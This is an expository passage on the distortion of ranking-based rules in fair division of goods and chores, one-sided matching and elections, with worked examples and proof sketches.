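The first fairness condition is *envy-freeness up to one good*, or EF1. An agent may prefer someone else's bundle to her own, but only if removing some single good from that bundle would end the preference. Rankings are enough to guarantee EF1 through *round robin*, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order, each picking her favourite remaining good. An agent likes each of her picks at least as much as any other agent's pick in the next round, so removing the other agent's first pick would end any envy. The rankings needn't be complete. If 3 heirs divide 12 items, each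 can rank just her top nine, because the executor can hand out the last three arbitrarily, one to each heir.

Randomised rules can satisfy EF1 without worsening their worst-case guarantee. One such rule draws the order of the agents at random and then runs round robin. Each agent has the j-th turn with probability 1/n, and at that turn at least one of her top j goods is still there. Her expected value is therefore at least 1/n of her total value for all the goods. That total is 1, so the expected welfare of the n agents is at least 1 and the distortion is at most n.

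Deterministic rules do much worse. Suppose ten agents divide ten goods. A rule that guarantees EF1 from rankings has to give each agent exactly one good, since an agent with none might value all ten goods equally while somebody else holds at least two. Now let all ten agents rank a piano first. Below the piano, they form five pairs, and the two members of each pair have the same second choice, a different good for each pair. These values fit the rankings:

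- The agent who gets the piano values all ten goods at 1/10 each.
- Her partner values only the piano.
- In each of the other four pairs, at least one agent misses the pair's second choice. She values that good and the piano at 1/2 each, and her partner values only the piano.

Everyone except the piano's owner then has a good worth nothing to them, and the welfare is 0.1. The executor could instead have given the piano to the owner's partner and the four second choices to the agents who did not get them, for a welfare of 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3. The ratio is 30. With n agents it is n²/4 + n/2 when n is even, and a small change to the example covers odd n.

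The better division also gives everyone exactly one good, so the loss doesn't come from comparing a fair division with an unfair one. The distortion need not grow faster than n², because in round robin the agent who picks first in each round gets at least 1/n of her total value. Welfare is therefore at least 1/n, while the optimum is at most n. The best distortion for deterministic EF1 rules is thus Θ(n²), compared with Θ(n) for randomised ones. Without a fairness requirement, the lottery made no difference to the guarantee. Halpern and Shah quote a result by Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020) that when the agents' values are known, requiring fairness reduces welfare by a factor of order √n in the worst case.

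The second condition uses the *maximin share*. An agent's maximin share is the most she could guarantee herself if she divided the goods into n bundles and received the one she values least. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016), in *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations*, give the example of an agent who values five goods at 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. With three agents, her share is 1/2, because one of the three bundles is always worth 1/2 or less. With two agents, it rises to 1, because she can put the two goods worth 1/2 in one bundle and the remaining three in the other.

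Suppose a rule guarantees each agent only some positive fraction of her share. The distortion is still Θ(n²) for deterministic rules and Θ(n) for randomised ones, however small the fraction. When there are as many goods as agents, an agent who values them all equally has a positive share, so the rule must again give every agent exactly one good, and the piano example applies.

### What fraction of the share rankings can guarantee

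The objective can instead be to guarantee every agent as large a fraction of her maximin share as possible, regardless of total welfare. This avoids the objection to comparing utilities between people, because an agent's fraction depends only on her own values and stays the same if all of them are multiplied by ten.

Knowing only the rankings still limits what a rule can guarantee, even with two agents. Suppose both agents rank m goods identically, and the rule should guarantee each agent a fraction α of her share. The agent who gets the top good might value all goods equally. Her share is then about m/2 goods, so she needs about αm/2 of them. The other agent might value the top good as much as all the rest together, and the rest equally. Her share is then the value of the m − 1 other goods, so she needs about αm of them. Together they need about 3αm/2 goods, but there are only m, so α can't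 be much above 2/3 when m is large.

With n agents, the requirements are αm/n, αm/(n − 1) and so on up to αm. They add up to αmHₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so m goods can meet them only if α is at most about 1/Hₙ. This limit, due to Amanatidis and colleagues, falls slowly, from about 34 per cent for 10 agents to 19 per cent for 100, whereas the guarantee for total welfare falls from 10 per cent of the optimum to 1 per cent.

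Amanatidis and colleagues could guarantee only a fraction of order 1/√n. Halpern and Shah raised this to 1/(2Hₙ), which settled the growth rate as logarithmic. Their rule is a *picking sequence*, a fixed list of turns in which each agent takes her favourite remaining good. Agent i has her first turn in position i, and her later turns come at least once every 2Hₙ(n − i + 1) positions on average. With ten agents, this means a turn about every 59 picks for the first agent and about every six for the last. The last agent needs more frequent turns because her share can be a larger part of what is left when she starts. Her nine favourite goods may already be gone, and if she values each of them as much as all the other goods together, her share equals the full value of those other goods. The first agent's share is never more than a tenth of her total. The required turns fill only about half of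 a long sequence, which leaves enough room to schedule them all on time even after rounding.

Huang and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*, nearly close the remaining factor of 2. In their model, goods arrive one at a time, and the rule may take a good from an agent only if it gives her another that she values at least as much. Fixed picking sequences guarantee 2/3 of the share for two agents, 1/2 for three, and just under 1/Hₙ for large n. The same sequences work when all the goods are available from the start, so 2/3 is the best fraction that rankings allow for two agents. Within the online model, Huang and Teh found that a rule given the exact values could do no better for up to 33 agents. They also found that a rule that must satisfy EF1 as well can guarantee only 1/n of the share.

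When all the goods are present and the agents report their values honestly, agents can be guaranteed much more. Two agents can both get their full shares if one divides the goods and the other chooses. For any number of agents, Huang and Zhou proved the best known fraction, 7/9. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1 when there are enough agents. Using only rankings therefore loses a factor of order log n on this objective.

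That advantage depends on honest reports. In cut and choose, the divider can exploit what she knows about the other agent's taste. Amanatidis and colleagues showed that with two agents and at least four goods, no truthful deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than half of the share, even if it asks for exact values. With four or five goods, a simple ordinal rule achieves that half: one agent takes her favourite good and the other gets everything else. Asking for exact values therefore does not improve the guarantee of such a mechanism when there are four or five goods.

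Rankings are not enough, however, to guarantee *envy-freeness up to any good* (EFX), which requires envy to disappear whichever single good is removed from the other bundle. Suppose two agents rank four goods identically. If each gets two goods, the agent without the top good might value it at 1 and the other three at 0.3 each. Her bundle is then worth 0.6 to her, so she would envy the other agent even if only the top good remained in that bundle. If one agent gets three or more goods, the other might value all four equally and would still be envious after one was removed. Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2026), in *Approximate-EFX Allocations with Ordinal and Limited Cardinal Information*, measure how close an allocation comes to EFX by how much each agent's bundle is guaranteed to be worth to her, as a fraction of another agent's bundle after any one good is removed. With only the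 rankings of n agents over m goods, the best possible guarantee is 1/(m − n). For 3 agents and 100 goods that is 1/97, while an algorithm with access to the values can guarantee about 0.618 for any number of agents and goods.

### Chores

Rankings do better when the items are chores, such as cleaning shifts, that give an agent disutility. An agent's maximin share is now the smallest disutility she can achieve for her worst bundle when she divides the chores into n bundles. A rule with ratio α gives no agent a disutility above α times her share, so α is at least 1 and smaller is better.

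Round robin already has a ratio of at most 2 for any number of agents. Each agent picks the least costly chore left. Apart from her last pick, each chore she takes costs her no more than any of the n − 1 chores that the others take before her next turn. Together, all her picks but the last therefore cost at most 1/n of the total, which is no more than her share. Her last pick can't cost more than her share either, because some bundle has to contain that chore. For goods, the corresponding argument guarantees only the value of an average bundle minus that of the most valuable good, which may be nothing.

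Better picking sequences lower the ratio. Aziz, Li and Wu reached 5/3, and *On picking sequences for chores* (2022) improved on that. The best ratio known from rankings of single chores is now 8/5. *Strategyproof and Approximately Maxmin Fair Share Allocation of Chores* (2019) used an example with 2 agents and 4 chores to show that no deterministic rule can get below 4/3. Unlike the loss for goods, the loss for chores stays below a constant for any number of agents.

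Two papers from 2026 get closer to 1 by letting the rule ask an agent which of two bundles she prefers. The answers are still ordinal, since they contain no numbers, but they reveal much more than a ranking of single items. The rule could tell the two sisters apart with one such question, by asking whether a sister prefers the first ten items or the other 90.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores*, define distortion for this setting as the ratio a rule achieves from bundle comparisons, divided by the best ratio possible with known costs. They prove that the best achievable distortion is at most 13/11, or about 1.18, for any number of agents. Their lower bound of 31/30 comes from a case with 4 agents and 11 chores, where two sets of costs produce the same answers to every comparison. Each set has an allocation that comes arbitrarily close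 to giving everyone her share, but no single allocation is good for both. If some allocation meets every agent's share exactly, the comparisons are enough to identify it, so nothing is lost by not knowing the costs.

For any fixed number of agents, the rule of Lin, Tao and colleagues gets within any chosen margin of the ratio 13/11 using order log m comparisons. Their EF1 result for chores also uses order log m comparisons but covers only three agents. Later work extends it to any fixed number of agents.

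Lin, Liu and colleagues show that, for any ε between 0 and 1 and enough agents, bundle comparisons can guarantee everyone at least 1 − ε of her maximin share of goods, or a cost of at most 1 + ε times her maximin share of chores. The logarithmic loss for goods therefore comes from ranking items one by one, and a rule can avoid it by having agents compare bundles, without needing numerical values.

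## Matching each agent to one item

Many goods are assigned one to a person, such as school places, flats and places on a family doctor's list. Economists call the problem of assigning them *one-sided matching*, because the agents rank the items but the items have no preferences. There are n agents and n items, and each agent gets exactly one item.

With unrestricted utilities, the best distortion a randomised rule can achieve is again n. If all agents rank the items identically, some agent gets the top item with probability at most 1/n, and her value for it may be the only nonzero value. A uniformly random matching achieves distortion n because it includes each pair of the optimal matching with probability 1/n. Deterministic rules again have unbounded distortion.

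Normalising utilities helps when each agent gets only one item, although it didn't when one agent could take many. The sister who valued all 100 household items equally added 0.9 to the best division by taking 90 of them, but she would add only 0.01 if she could take just one. A matching can therefore have high welfare only if many agents each place a high value on a single item, and such items are easier to identify from rankings. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014) proved that the best possible distortion falls to Θ(√n) under both unit-sum and unit-range utilities.

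### Random serial dictatorship

The mechanism that achieves this rate is *random serial dictatorship*:

1. Draw an order of the agents uniformly at random.
2. Let the first agent take her favourite item.
3. Let each later agent take her favourite among the items left, until everyone has one.

The mechanism is truthful. An agent's ballot affects neither her place in the order nor the items left when her turn comes, so she can't do better than take her real favourite among them.

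Suppose three tenants all rank an attic first, a balcony room second and a cellar third. Two of them value the attic at 1 and the other rooms at 0, while the third values both the attic and the balcony room at 1 and the cellar at 0. The best matching gives the third tenant the balcony room and one of the others the attic, for a welfare of 2. Under random serial dictatorship, each tenant has a one-in-three chance of getting each room, so the expected welfare is 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and the ratio of the best welfare to the expected welfare is 1.5. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found that, for three agents with unit-range utilities, this ratio is the worst possible under random serial dictatorship and no ordinal mechanism can guarantee a lower one.

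Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2018) proved in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* that the ratio is at most √(e·n) for any number of agents with unit-range utilities, where e is about 2.718. Their proof combines two lower bounds on expected welfare. The welfare is at least 1, because whoever goes first gets her favourite item, and it is also at least OPT²/(e·n), where OPT is the welfare of the best matching.

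To prove the latter, we fix a best matching and let R be the total value, after t turns, of its pairs whose agent and item are both still unmatched. The next agent is equally likely to be any of the n − t who remain. If her item from the best matching is still available, she takes an item she values at least as much. Her turn therefore adds at least R/(n − t) to the expected welfare.

Her turn also removes pairs from R. Removing her own pair lowers R by R/(n − t) in expectation, which her gain makes up for. If she takes an item from another agent's pair, that pair is removed too, which lowers R by a further L, between 0 and 1. Nothing makes up for this displacement loss, so the expected welfare is at least OPT minus the expected total of the displacement losses.

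How large can that total be? Consider R/(n − t), the average remaining value per remaining agent. It starts at OPT/n and can't fall below zero. Removing a random agent with her own pair leaves it unchanged in expectation, while a displacement lowers it by L divided by the number of agents left. Displacements lower the average least when they come early, so a total loss of S lowers it by at least ln(n/(n − S)). Since this can't exceed OPT/n in expectation, the expected total loss is at most n(1 − e^(−OPT/n)), and hence

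expected welfare ≥ OPT − n(1 − e^(−OPT/n)) ≥ OPT²/(e·n).

The last step sets x = OPT/n in the inequality x − 1 + e^(−x) ≥ x²/e, which holds for x between 0 and 1.

The distortion is therefore at most OPT and at most e·n/OPT. The worst case is when these bounds are equal, at OPT = √(e·n). With 100 agents, the distortion is at most 16.5, and it is at most 2.72 if the best matching gives every agent an item worth 1 to her.

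The same bound holds for unit-sum utilities. The OPT²/(e·n) argument applies to any values between 0 and 1, and the expected welfare is at least 1, as it was for round robin in a random order.

### Why rankings can't beat √n

For unit-range utilities, identical ballots are enough to prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound. Suppose 100 agents rank 100 items in the same order. Ninety of them value only the top item, at 1. The other ten are numbered 1 to 10, and agent k values only the top k items, at 1 each. The best matching gives each agent k the kth item, for a welfare of 10.

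If we assign the tastes to the agents at random, as in the proof for divided goods, every rule's average welfare is (55 + 90)/100 = 1.45, so the ratio is at least 6.9 for some assignment. With n agents, the same construction gives a ratio of about √n/1.5. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use a version that removes the ties through small differences between the values.

With unit-sum utilities, identical ballots alone do not force a large distortion on randomized mechanisms. A uniformly random matching then has an expected welfare of exactly 1, and the earlier limit of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on the best welfare still applies. Even with 10,000 agents, the best welfare is therefore at most 9.8 times the expected welfare of the random matching.

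The proof for unit-sum utilities therefore divides the agents into √n groups of √n agents. With 10,000 agents, there are 100 groups of 100, and each group has its own favourite among the first 100 items. All members of a group submit the same ranking, but one of them values only the favourite, while the other 99 value each of the first 100 items at 1/100. The best matching gives the favourite to that one agent in every group, for a welfare of 100. These agents can't be identified from the rankings, so any rule gives each item to the right agent with an average probability of at most 1/100. Otherwise, the item is worth at most 1/100 to whoever gets it. The expected total welfare is therefore at most 1.99, and the ratio is at least 50.

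These examples depend on sharp drops in value that a strict ranking doesn't reveal. In the unit-range example, every utility is 0 or 1, but the ballots don't show where each agent's utilities drop from 1 to 0. Adamczyk and colleagues also studied agents who report which items they find acceptable, with each agent choosing at random among the acceptable items left. Random serial dictatorship then loses at most a factor of 3, however many agents there are. In the worst example they simulated, it lost a factor of about 2.28.

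The loss is also small if utilities fall evenly down the list. Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011), in *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, assume that an agent's first choice is worth 1, her last is worth 1/n, and the steps between them are equal. Any serial dictatorship then achieves at least half of the optimum, because the agent who picks t-th gets her t-th choice or better, and a random order guarantees at least 52.6 per cent. But if agents may submit short lists, with values falling evenly to 1/ℓ on a list of ℓ items, the loss can be of order n^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Bhalgat and colleagues also proposed a measure that uses no utilities, the share of agents who like their item at least as much as the one they would get in a given fixed matching. Under random serial dictatorship, the expected share is about half or more, whichever matching is used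 for comparison.

### Asking for values, and doing without the lottery

No truthful mechanism can beat the √n rate, even one that asks every agent for exact utilities. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this with a few specialists, who each want a different item most, and a crowd who all want the same item most. With 10,000 agents, for example, 100 are specialists. Each specialist values a different one of the first 100 items at 1 and the other 99 at between 0.01 and 0.02. The remaining 9,900 agents all value item 1 at 1 and the other 99 at between 0.01 and 0.02. Every agent values the items outside the first 100 at almost nothing.

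We can assume that the mechanism treats all agents alike, because shuffling their names first doesn't weaken its guarantee. An agent with the crowd's tastes then gets at most about 0.0004 in expected utility, since thousands of others have the same tastes and must get the same expected utility. If the specialist for item 50 got it with probability p, an agent with the crowd's tastes could pose as that specialist and expect at least 0.01p. In a truthful mechanism, this can't be more than the agent gets by reporting honestly, so p is at most about 0.04. The expected welfare is therefore at most about 8, while giving each specialist her own item would yield 100.

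Asking agents for values can still improve the constant. For three agents, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe a truthful mechanism in which the first agent gets a lottery that depends on her value for her second choice, the next agent picks freely, and the last takes what is left. Its distortion is 1.43, compared with 1.5 for the best ordinal mechanism. A mechanism that needn't be truthful can reduce distortion much more with a few value queries.

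Deterministic rules do far worse than lotteries. With unit-sum utilities, their best distortion is Θ(n²). In *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026) credit this result to a 2022 paper by Georgios Amanatidis and others. Any deterministic rule that always gives at least one agent her first choice achieves this distortion, because the welfare is then at least 1/n, as under round robin. The piano example shows why n² is unavoidable, and it applies here unchanged because each agent in it had to receive exactly one good.

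With unit-range utilities, the deterministic bound is of order n, because an agent who gets her first choice contributes 1. Suppose all agents submit the same ranking, and everyone except the agent who gets the top item values each item ranked above her own at 1 and the rest at 0. Giving each of these agents the item ranked just above hers raises welfare from 1 to n − 1. With 100 agents, that is a factor of 99, while random serial dictatorship never loses more than a factor of 16.5.

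### When cost is distance

Another model replaces normalised utilities with distances. Agents and items are points in an unknown space, an agent's cost is the distance to her item, and each ballot ranks the items from nearest to farthest. The aim is to keep the total cost low, so distortion is now the mechanism's expected total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost. Distances obey the *triangle inequality*, which means that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance via a third.

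This rules out many of the bad cases above, but not the one that Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2016) use against serial dictatorship with a fixed order in *Truthful Facility Assignment with Resource Augmentation*. Five agents live along a road at kilometres 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. There are items at kilometres 2, 4, 8 and 16, and one just to the left of kilometre 0. The best matching gives the first agent the item near 0 and everyone else the item where they live, for a total distance of about 1 kilometre.

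Now suppose the agents choose from left to right. The first agent is slightly closer to the item at 2 than to the one near 0, so she takes it. The agent at 2 has lost her item and is slightly closer to the one at 4, so she takes that. The agents at 4 and 8 are displaced in the same way, and the agent at 16 is left with the item near 0. The total distance is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31.

With n agents the ratio is 2ⁿ − 1, and Caragiannis and colleagues proved that serial dictatorship never does worse. For 20 agents the ratio is more than a million, though the example then requires implausible distances. If the first agent lives a metre from the origin, the twentieth lives 524 kilometres away.

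If the agents choose in a random order, the expected cost in this example is below 3.2 times the optimum for any number of agents. This is because the chain reaches the k-th agent only if the first k agents choose from left to right, which has probability 1/k!.

Random serial dictatorship has a distortion of at most n on every input, and the proof by induction is short. Suppose the bound holds for n − 1 agents. The first agent drawn, i, takes her nearest item, at distance dᵢ. The agent who had this item in the best matching can take the one that i would have had. By the triangle inequality, this swap raises the lowest possible cost for the remaining agents by at most dᵢ. The expected total cost is therefore at most

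(1/n) · Σᵢ [dᵢ + (n − 1)(OPT + dᵢ)] = (n − 1) · OPT + Σᵢ dᵢ ≤ n · OPT,

where OPT is now the lowest possible cost. The last step holds because no matching can put agents closer to their items than their nearest ones.

### Why distance does not give a constant

When a group elects a single candidate and voters want to be close to the winner, the best rules keep the total distance within a constant factor of the minimum. All voters share the winner, but in a matching, an agent who takes an item may leave its intended owner to take an item intended for someone else. In the inductive proof, each choice can raise the minimum total distance for the agents still unmatched, and the increase can be larger when a displaced agent travels farther.

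The triangle inequality helps much more when the goal is to maximise total distance than when it is to minimise it. Anshelevich and Zhu (2017), in *Tradeoffs Between Information and Ordinal Approximation for Bipartite Matching*, consider agents who want distant partners, for example because a project needs different skills. If the pair of agent 1 and item 1 has value 1, then the three other pairs formed from agents 1 and 2 and items 1 and 2 must be worth at least 1 in total. A mechanism that misses a valuable pair can therefore still gain some value from neighbouring pairs. A uniformly random matching loses at most a factor of 3, and random serial dictatorship at most about 2.41. The inequality doesn't limit the loss in this way when minimising, because the best matching may have a total distance near zero, and any mistake is then large in proportion.

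In *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences*, Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2023) proved that no ordinal rule, even a randomised one, has constant distortion for distance costs. They place eight agents at the ends of a branching tree and seven items at its forks, with an eighth item above the top fork. Agents prefer the items in their own branch, but every branch has one more agent than items, so at least one agent must get an item outside it.

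The ballots fit eight sets of distances, each with a different special agent. The special agent is at distance 1 from every item. Each other agent is at distance 0 from the items in her own part of the tree and at distance 2 from the rest. Matching the special agent to the eighth item gives a total distance of 1, but the rule can't identify her from the ballots.

For any deterministic matching, we can find a bad case by walking down the tree. At each fork, some agent below it has an item from outside the branch, and we continue into the half that does not contain her. The agent at the end of the walk is the special one. Each of the three agents passed over is at distance 2 from her item, so the total distance is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. With n agents, the path has log₂ n forks, so the ratio is at least 2 log₂ n + 1. For lotteries, the ratio is at least log₂ n + 1, or 11 for 1,024 agents.

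### Results from 2026

Until recently, the best known lower bound on the distortion of random serial dictatorship under distance costs was about n^0.29, so the true distortion could have been well below n. The bound came from Caragiannis and colleagues, who placed growing groups of agents and items along the road so that a random order was less likely to break the chain. The chain passes through a group if the last agent to arrive, among that group and all the groups to its left, belongs to the group itself. If each new group quadruples the total number of agents, this happens with probability 3/4. The distance doubles at each step, so the expected cost grows by a factor of 1.5 each time n quadruples, which gives the n^0.29 bound.

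In November 2026, Charikar and colleagues raised the lower bound to order n/√(log n), so the simple guarantee of n is nearly the best possible for this mechanism. In their example, displaced agents can reach each location from several others, which gives the chain many routes. This refuted a conjecture that the distortion was at most n^(1 − ε) for some constant ε > 0.

The same paper gives the first mechanism whose distortion grows more slowly than n, at a rate of n^0.79. The mechanism builds on an observation by Anari and colleagues that random serial dictatorship incurs most of its cost at the end. If random serial dictatorship stops with k agents unmatched, its expected cost is at most (n − k)/(k + 1) times the optimum. With 1,000 agents, the expected cost of matching the first 990 is at most 90 times the optimum, while the bound for matching all of them is 1,000 times the optimum.

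The mechanism matches the last agents using clusters, an idea from the deterministic rule of Anari and colleagues. Every agent starts as her own cluster. A cluster of s agents has one representative and claims her s favourite items. Two clusters that claim the same item must be close, so they merge and keep one of the two representatives. When no claims overlap, each cluster has as many items as agents. The deterministic rule then matches the agents in each cluster to its items arbitrarily, which gives a distortion of O(n²).

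Charikar and colleagues use the clusters only to place agents left over at the end. Each leftover agent takes a free item from her own cluster. If none is free, an agent from another cluster must hold one of that cluster's items. She takes that item, and the displaced agent looks for an item in her own cluster in the same way, until somebody finds a free one. This chain of reassignments needs to visit each cluster at most once, so each leftover agent adds at most the sum of the clusters' widths to the cost.

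When two clusters of equal size and radius x merge, the new radius is at most 3x, so the sum of the radii grows by a factor of at most 3/2 each time the cluster size doubles. With a suitable random choice of representatives, the expected sum of the widths is at most 2·n^0.585 times the optimum. Stopping when about n^0.21 agents are left balances the two costs, which are then both of order n^0.79. With the constants in the proof, the guarantee is 5·n^0.79, which is better than n only when there are more than about 2,300 agents.

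Lotteries matter much less here than under unit-sum utilities, where they reduce the distortion from order n² to order √n. *On Thin Perfect Matchings up to Polylogarithmic Factors* (2026) shows how to turn any lottery over matchings into one fixed matching while losing only logarithmic factors. So a deterministic rule can also achieve a distortion of n^0.79, up to such factors.

Under another well-known lottery, the *probabilistic serial* rule, all agents "eat" their favourite remaining item at the same speed, and the share an agent has eaten becomes her probability of getting it. When there are many copies of each agent and item, the rule produces almost the same probabilities as random serial dictatorship. But Charikar and colleagues proved that its worst-case distortion under distance costs grows exponentially, at a rate of about 1.054ⁿ. Stopping the eating slightly early and completing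 the matching from the doubled shares reduces the distortion to O(n).

Requiring truthfulness may also increase distortion. Charikar and colleagues proved that every truthful randomised mechanism has a distortion of at least 2^Ω(√(log n)), which grows faster than any power of log n. Random serial dictatorship is still the best truthful mechanism known. A deterministic truthful mechanism has a distortion of at least 2ⁿ − 1 if it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no reassignment could help one agent without hurting another. Anari and colleagues had already proved the same bound for deferred acceptance with fixed priorities, a method that many school systems use.

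### Points on a line, known locations and spare places

The distortion is constant when all agents and items lie on a line. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Matching on the Line* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2025) describes a deterministic rule with a distortion of 3. If the positions were known, it would be optimal to match agents to items in order from left to right. The ballots reveal enough of the order, up to reversal, to do this for the items in the middle, and the rule can assign the remaining items arbitrarily.

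No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose all agents submit the same ranking, and all items are in one building except the last-ranked, which is 2 kilometres away. One agent lives halfway between and the rest live in the building, but the rankings are identical, so any agent could be the one halfway. If the halfway agent gets the distant item, the total distance travelled is 1 kilometre. If anyone else gets it, that person travels 2 kilometres and the halfway agent travels 1, for a total of 3. A lottery cannot guarantee a ratio below 3 − 2/n, because some agent gets the distant item with probability at most 1/n, and that agent may be the one who lives halfway.

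A rule can also guarantee a factor of 3 in any space if the items' locations are known, as Anari and colleagues report from a 2021 paper by Anshelevich and Zhu. The rule treats each agent as if she were located at her favourite item, then finds the matching with the smallest total distance. Each agent's favourite item is no farther from her than the item she gets in the best matching, so by the triangle inequality the true total distance is at most three times the minimum. This case is closer to school choice than the fully unknown space is, because a district knows where its schools are even if it doesn't know whether a family would rather be near home or near a parent's work.

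Spare places help too, because they interrupt the chain of displacements. Caragiannis and colleagues compare serial dictatorship with extra capacity to the best matching without it. Doubling the capacity of every facility reduces the distortion from 2ⁿ − 1 to log₂(n + 1), which is 10 for 1,023 agents. Multiplying it by g ≥ 3 reduces the distortion to g/(g − 2), which is 3 when capacity is tripled. Leaving some agents without an item has a similar effect. If random serial dictatorship may stop once it has matched 90 per cent of the agents, its expected cost is at most 9 times that of the best complete matching, whatever the number of agents.

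## Elections with normalised utilities: losses that grow with the alternatives

When a group makes one common choice and utilities are unit-sum, the worst-case loss depends on the number of alternatives, m, and no longer on the number of agents, n. Each agent's favourite is worth at least 1/m to her, because that is her average utility, and no alternative is worth more than 1 to anyone. An alternative ranked first by a fixed share of agents therefore has guaranteed welfare that grows in proportion to n, as does the best possible welfare.

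This limits the distortion of plurality. Suppose 1,000 voters choose among ten projects. At least 100 voters rank the winner first, and each of these voters values it at 1/10 or more, so its welfare is at least 10. No project's welfare can exceed 1,000, so the distortion is at most 100. In general, with n voters and m alternatives, the winner has at least n/m first places and a welfare of at least n/m², so the distortion is at most m².

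For ten projects this gives 100, which is about twice the true figure. Let w be the winner and x any other project. The voters who rank w first value x no more than w. The others value x at 1 at most if they rank it first and at 1/2 at most if they don't. Since x has no more first places than w, its welfare can exceed w's by at most n/2. The ratio is therefore at most

1 + (n/2) / (n/m²) = m²/2 + 1,

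or 51 for ten projects. Plurality reaches 51 if all ten projects tie with 100 first places each, the supporters of w are indifferent among all ten, the supporters of x want only x, and the other 800 voters split their utility equally between their favourite and x. Then x is worth 510 and w is worth 10.

No deterministic rule can do much better. Suppose 900 voters choose among ten projects. Nine projects have 100 first places each, and every voter ranks the tenth, a library, second. If the rule picks the library, its total utility may be zero, because each voter may value only her favourite. If the rule picks one of the other nine, that project's 100 supporters may value all ten projects at 1/10 each, while the other 800 voters value their favourite and the library at 1/2 each. The winner's total utility is then 10 and the library's is 410, a ratio of 41. For m alternatives, the same example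 gives a ratio of m(m − 2)/2 + 1. Anshelevich and colleagues use a similar example with two runners-up, each second on half the ballots, which gives about half this ratio. Either version shows that the best deterministic distortion is Θ(m²).

When there are fewer agents than alternatives, the plurality winner may be ranked first by only one agent. The bound is then mn/2 + 1, which is lower than m²/2 + 1.

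### The case against Borda and Copeland

The *Borda* rule gives an alternative m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0, and elects the alternative with the most points. In the election with 900 voters, the library gets 7,200 points and no other project can get more than 6,500. Copeland's rule also elects the library, since 800 of the 900 voters prefer it to any given rival. If the voters get utility only from their favourites, the library's welfare is zero and the distortion is infinite. More generally, an ordinal rule that ever elects an alternative nobody ranks first has infinite distortion (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2023, *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting*).

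One may object that a measure that rates plurality above Borda and Copeland is suspect. Every voter ranks the library second out of ten, so it is an obvious compromise. If all voters like their top two projects equally, the library is worth 450 and each of the others only 50. Yet the library gets no votes under plurality, which counts only first places.

The objection is a good one, because the ratio is infinite only if 900 people get nothing from their second choice out of ten. That can happen, for example when nine clubs compete for a single grant and the losers get nothing, but most elections are not like that. The comparison also depends on the model. If costs are distances, Copeland's distortion is a constant while plurality's grows with m, and both Borda and Copeland perform better when rankings are noisy. The unit-sum bound is a good reason to avoid winners without first-place support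 only where voters may value just their favourite.

Rules other than plurality can also give this protection. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, observe that the m² argument works for any winner whose number of first places is at least a fixed fraction of the average, n/m. A designer can therefore discard the alternatives with fewer than half the average number of first places and use another rule to choose among the rest, with a distortion of at most 2m². The library would still be discarded, but the designer could use Borda or Copeland to choose among the remaining alternatives.

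### What a lottery can gain

In the earlier example with three voters, b could be worth up to 5/2 times as much as a, and a up to seven times as much as b, so the best deterministic choice was a. A lottery can do better. If it picks a with probability 10/17 and b with probability 7/17, its expected welfare is at least 11/17 of the optimum in both cases, so its distortion is about 1.545. Ebadian and colleagues give this as the best lottery for these ballots.

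Hedging with a lottery works less well as the number of alternatives grows. Suppose 1,000 voters choose among 100 alternatives and form ten groups of 100, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 1/10 or less. Let the voters in that group value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, and let the other 900 voters value all 100 alternatives at 1/100 each. The group's favourite then has a total welfare of 109, and every other alternative has 9. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so the ratio of the best possible welfare to the lottery's is at least 5.7.

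With m alternatives and √m groups, this argument gives Boutilier and colleagues' lower bound of about √m/2 on the distortion of every lottery. The number of voters again cancels out.

### The harmonic rule

Boutilier and colleagues also proposed a simple lottery that comes close to this bound. With probability 1/2, their *harmonic rule* draws an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws an alternative with probability proportional to its *harmonic score*, where each voter gives 1 point to her first choice, 1/2 to her second, 1/3 to her third and so on.

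These points are upper limits on utility because, as with ranked goods, a voter's k-th choice is worth at most 1/k to her. An alternative's harmonic score is therefore at least its welfare. The scores of all alternatives add up to nHₘ, where Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. If the best alternative has welfare OPT, the tails lottery picks it with probability at least OPT/(nHₘ). The heads lottery has an expected welfare of exactly n/m. Altogether,

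expected welfare ≥ n/(2m) + OPT²/(2nHₘ) ≥ OPT/√(m·Hₘ).

The last step holds because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The distortion is therefore at most √(m·Hₘ), which is 5.4 for ten alternatives, compared with 51 for plurality. One half covers the case where OPT is large, since many voters must then rank the best alternative highly and give it a high score, and the other covers the case where OPT is small and a uniform draw doesn't lose much.

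The harmonic rule is also truthful. It is equivalent to picking a random voter, then a random place on her ballot, and electing the alternative there. Higher places are at least as likely to be picked as lower ones, so she cannot gain by ranking an alternative above one she prefers. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh proved in 2018 that no truthful ordinal rule has distortion that grows more slowly than √(m log m), the harmonic rule's growth rate.

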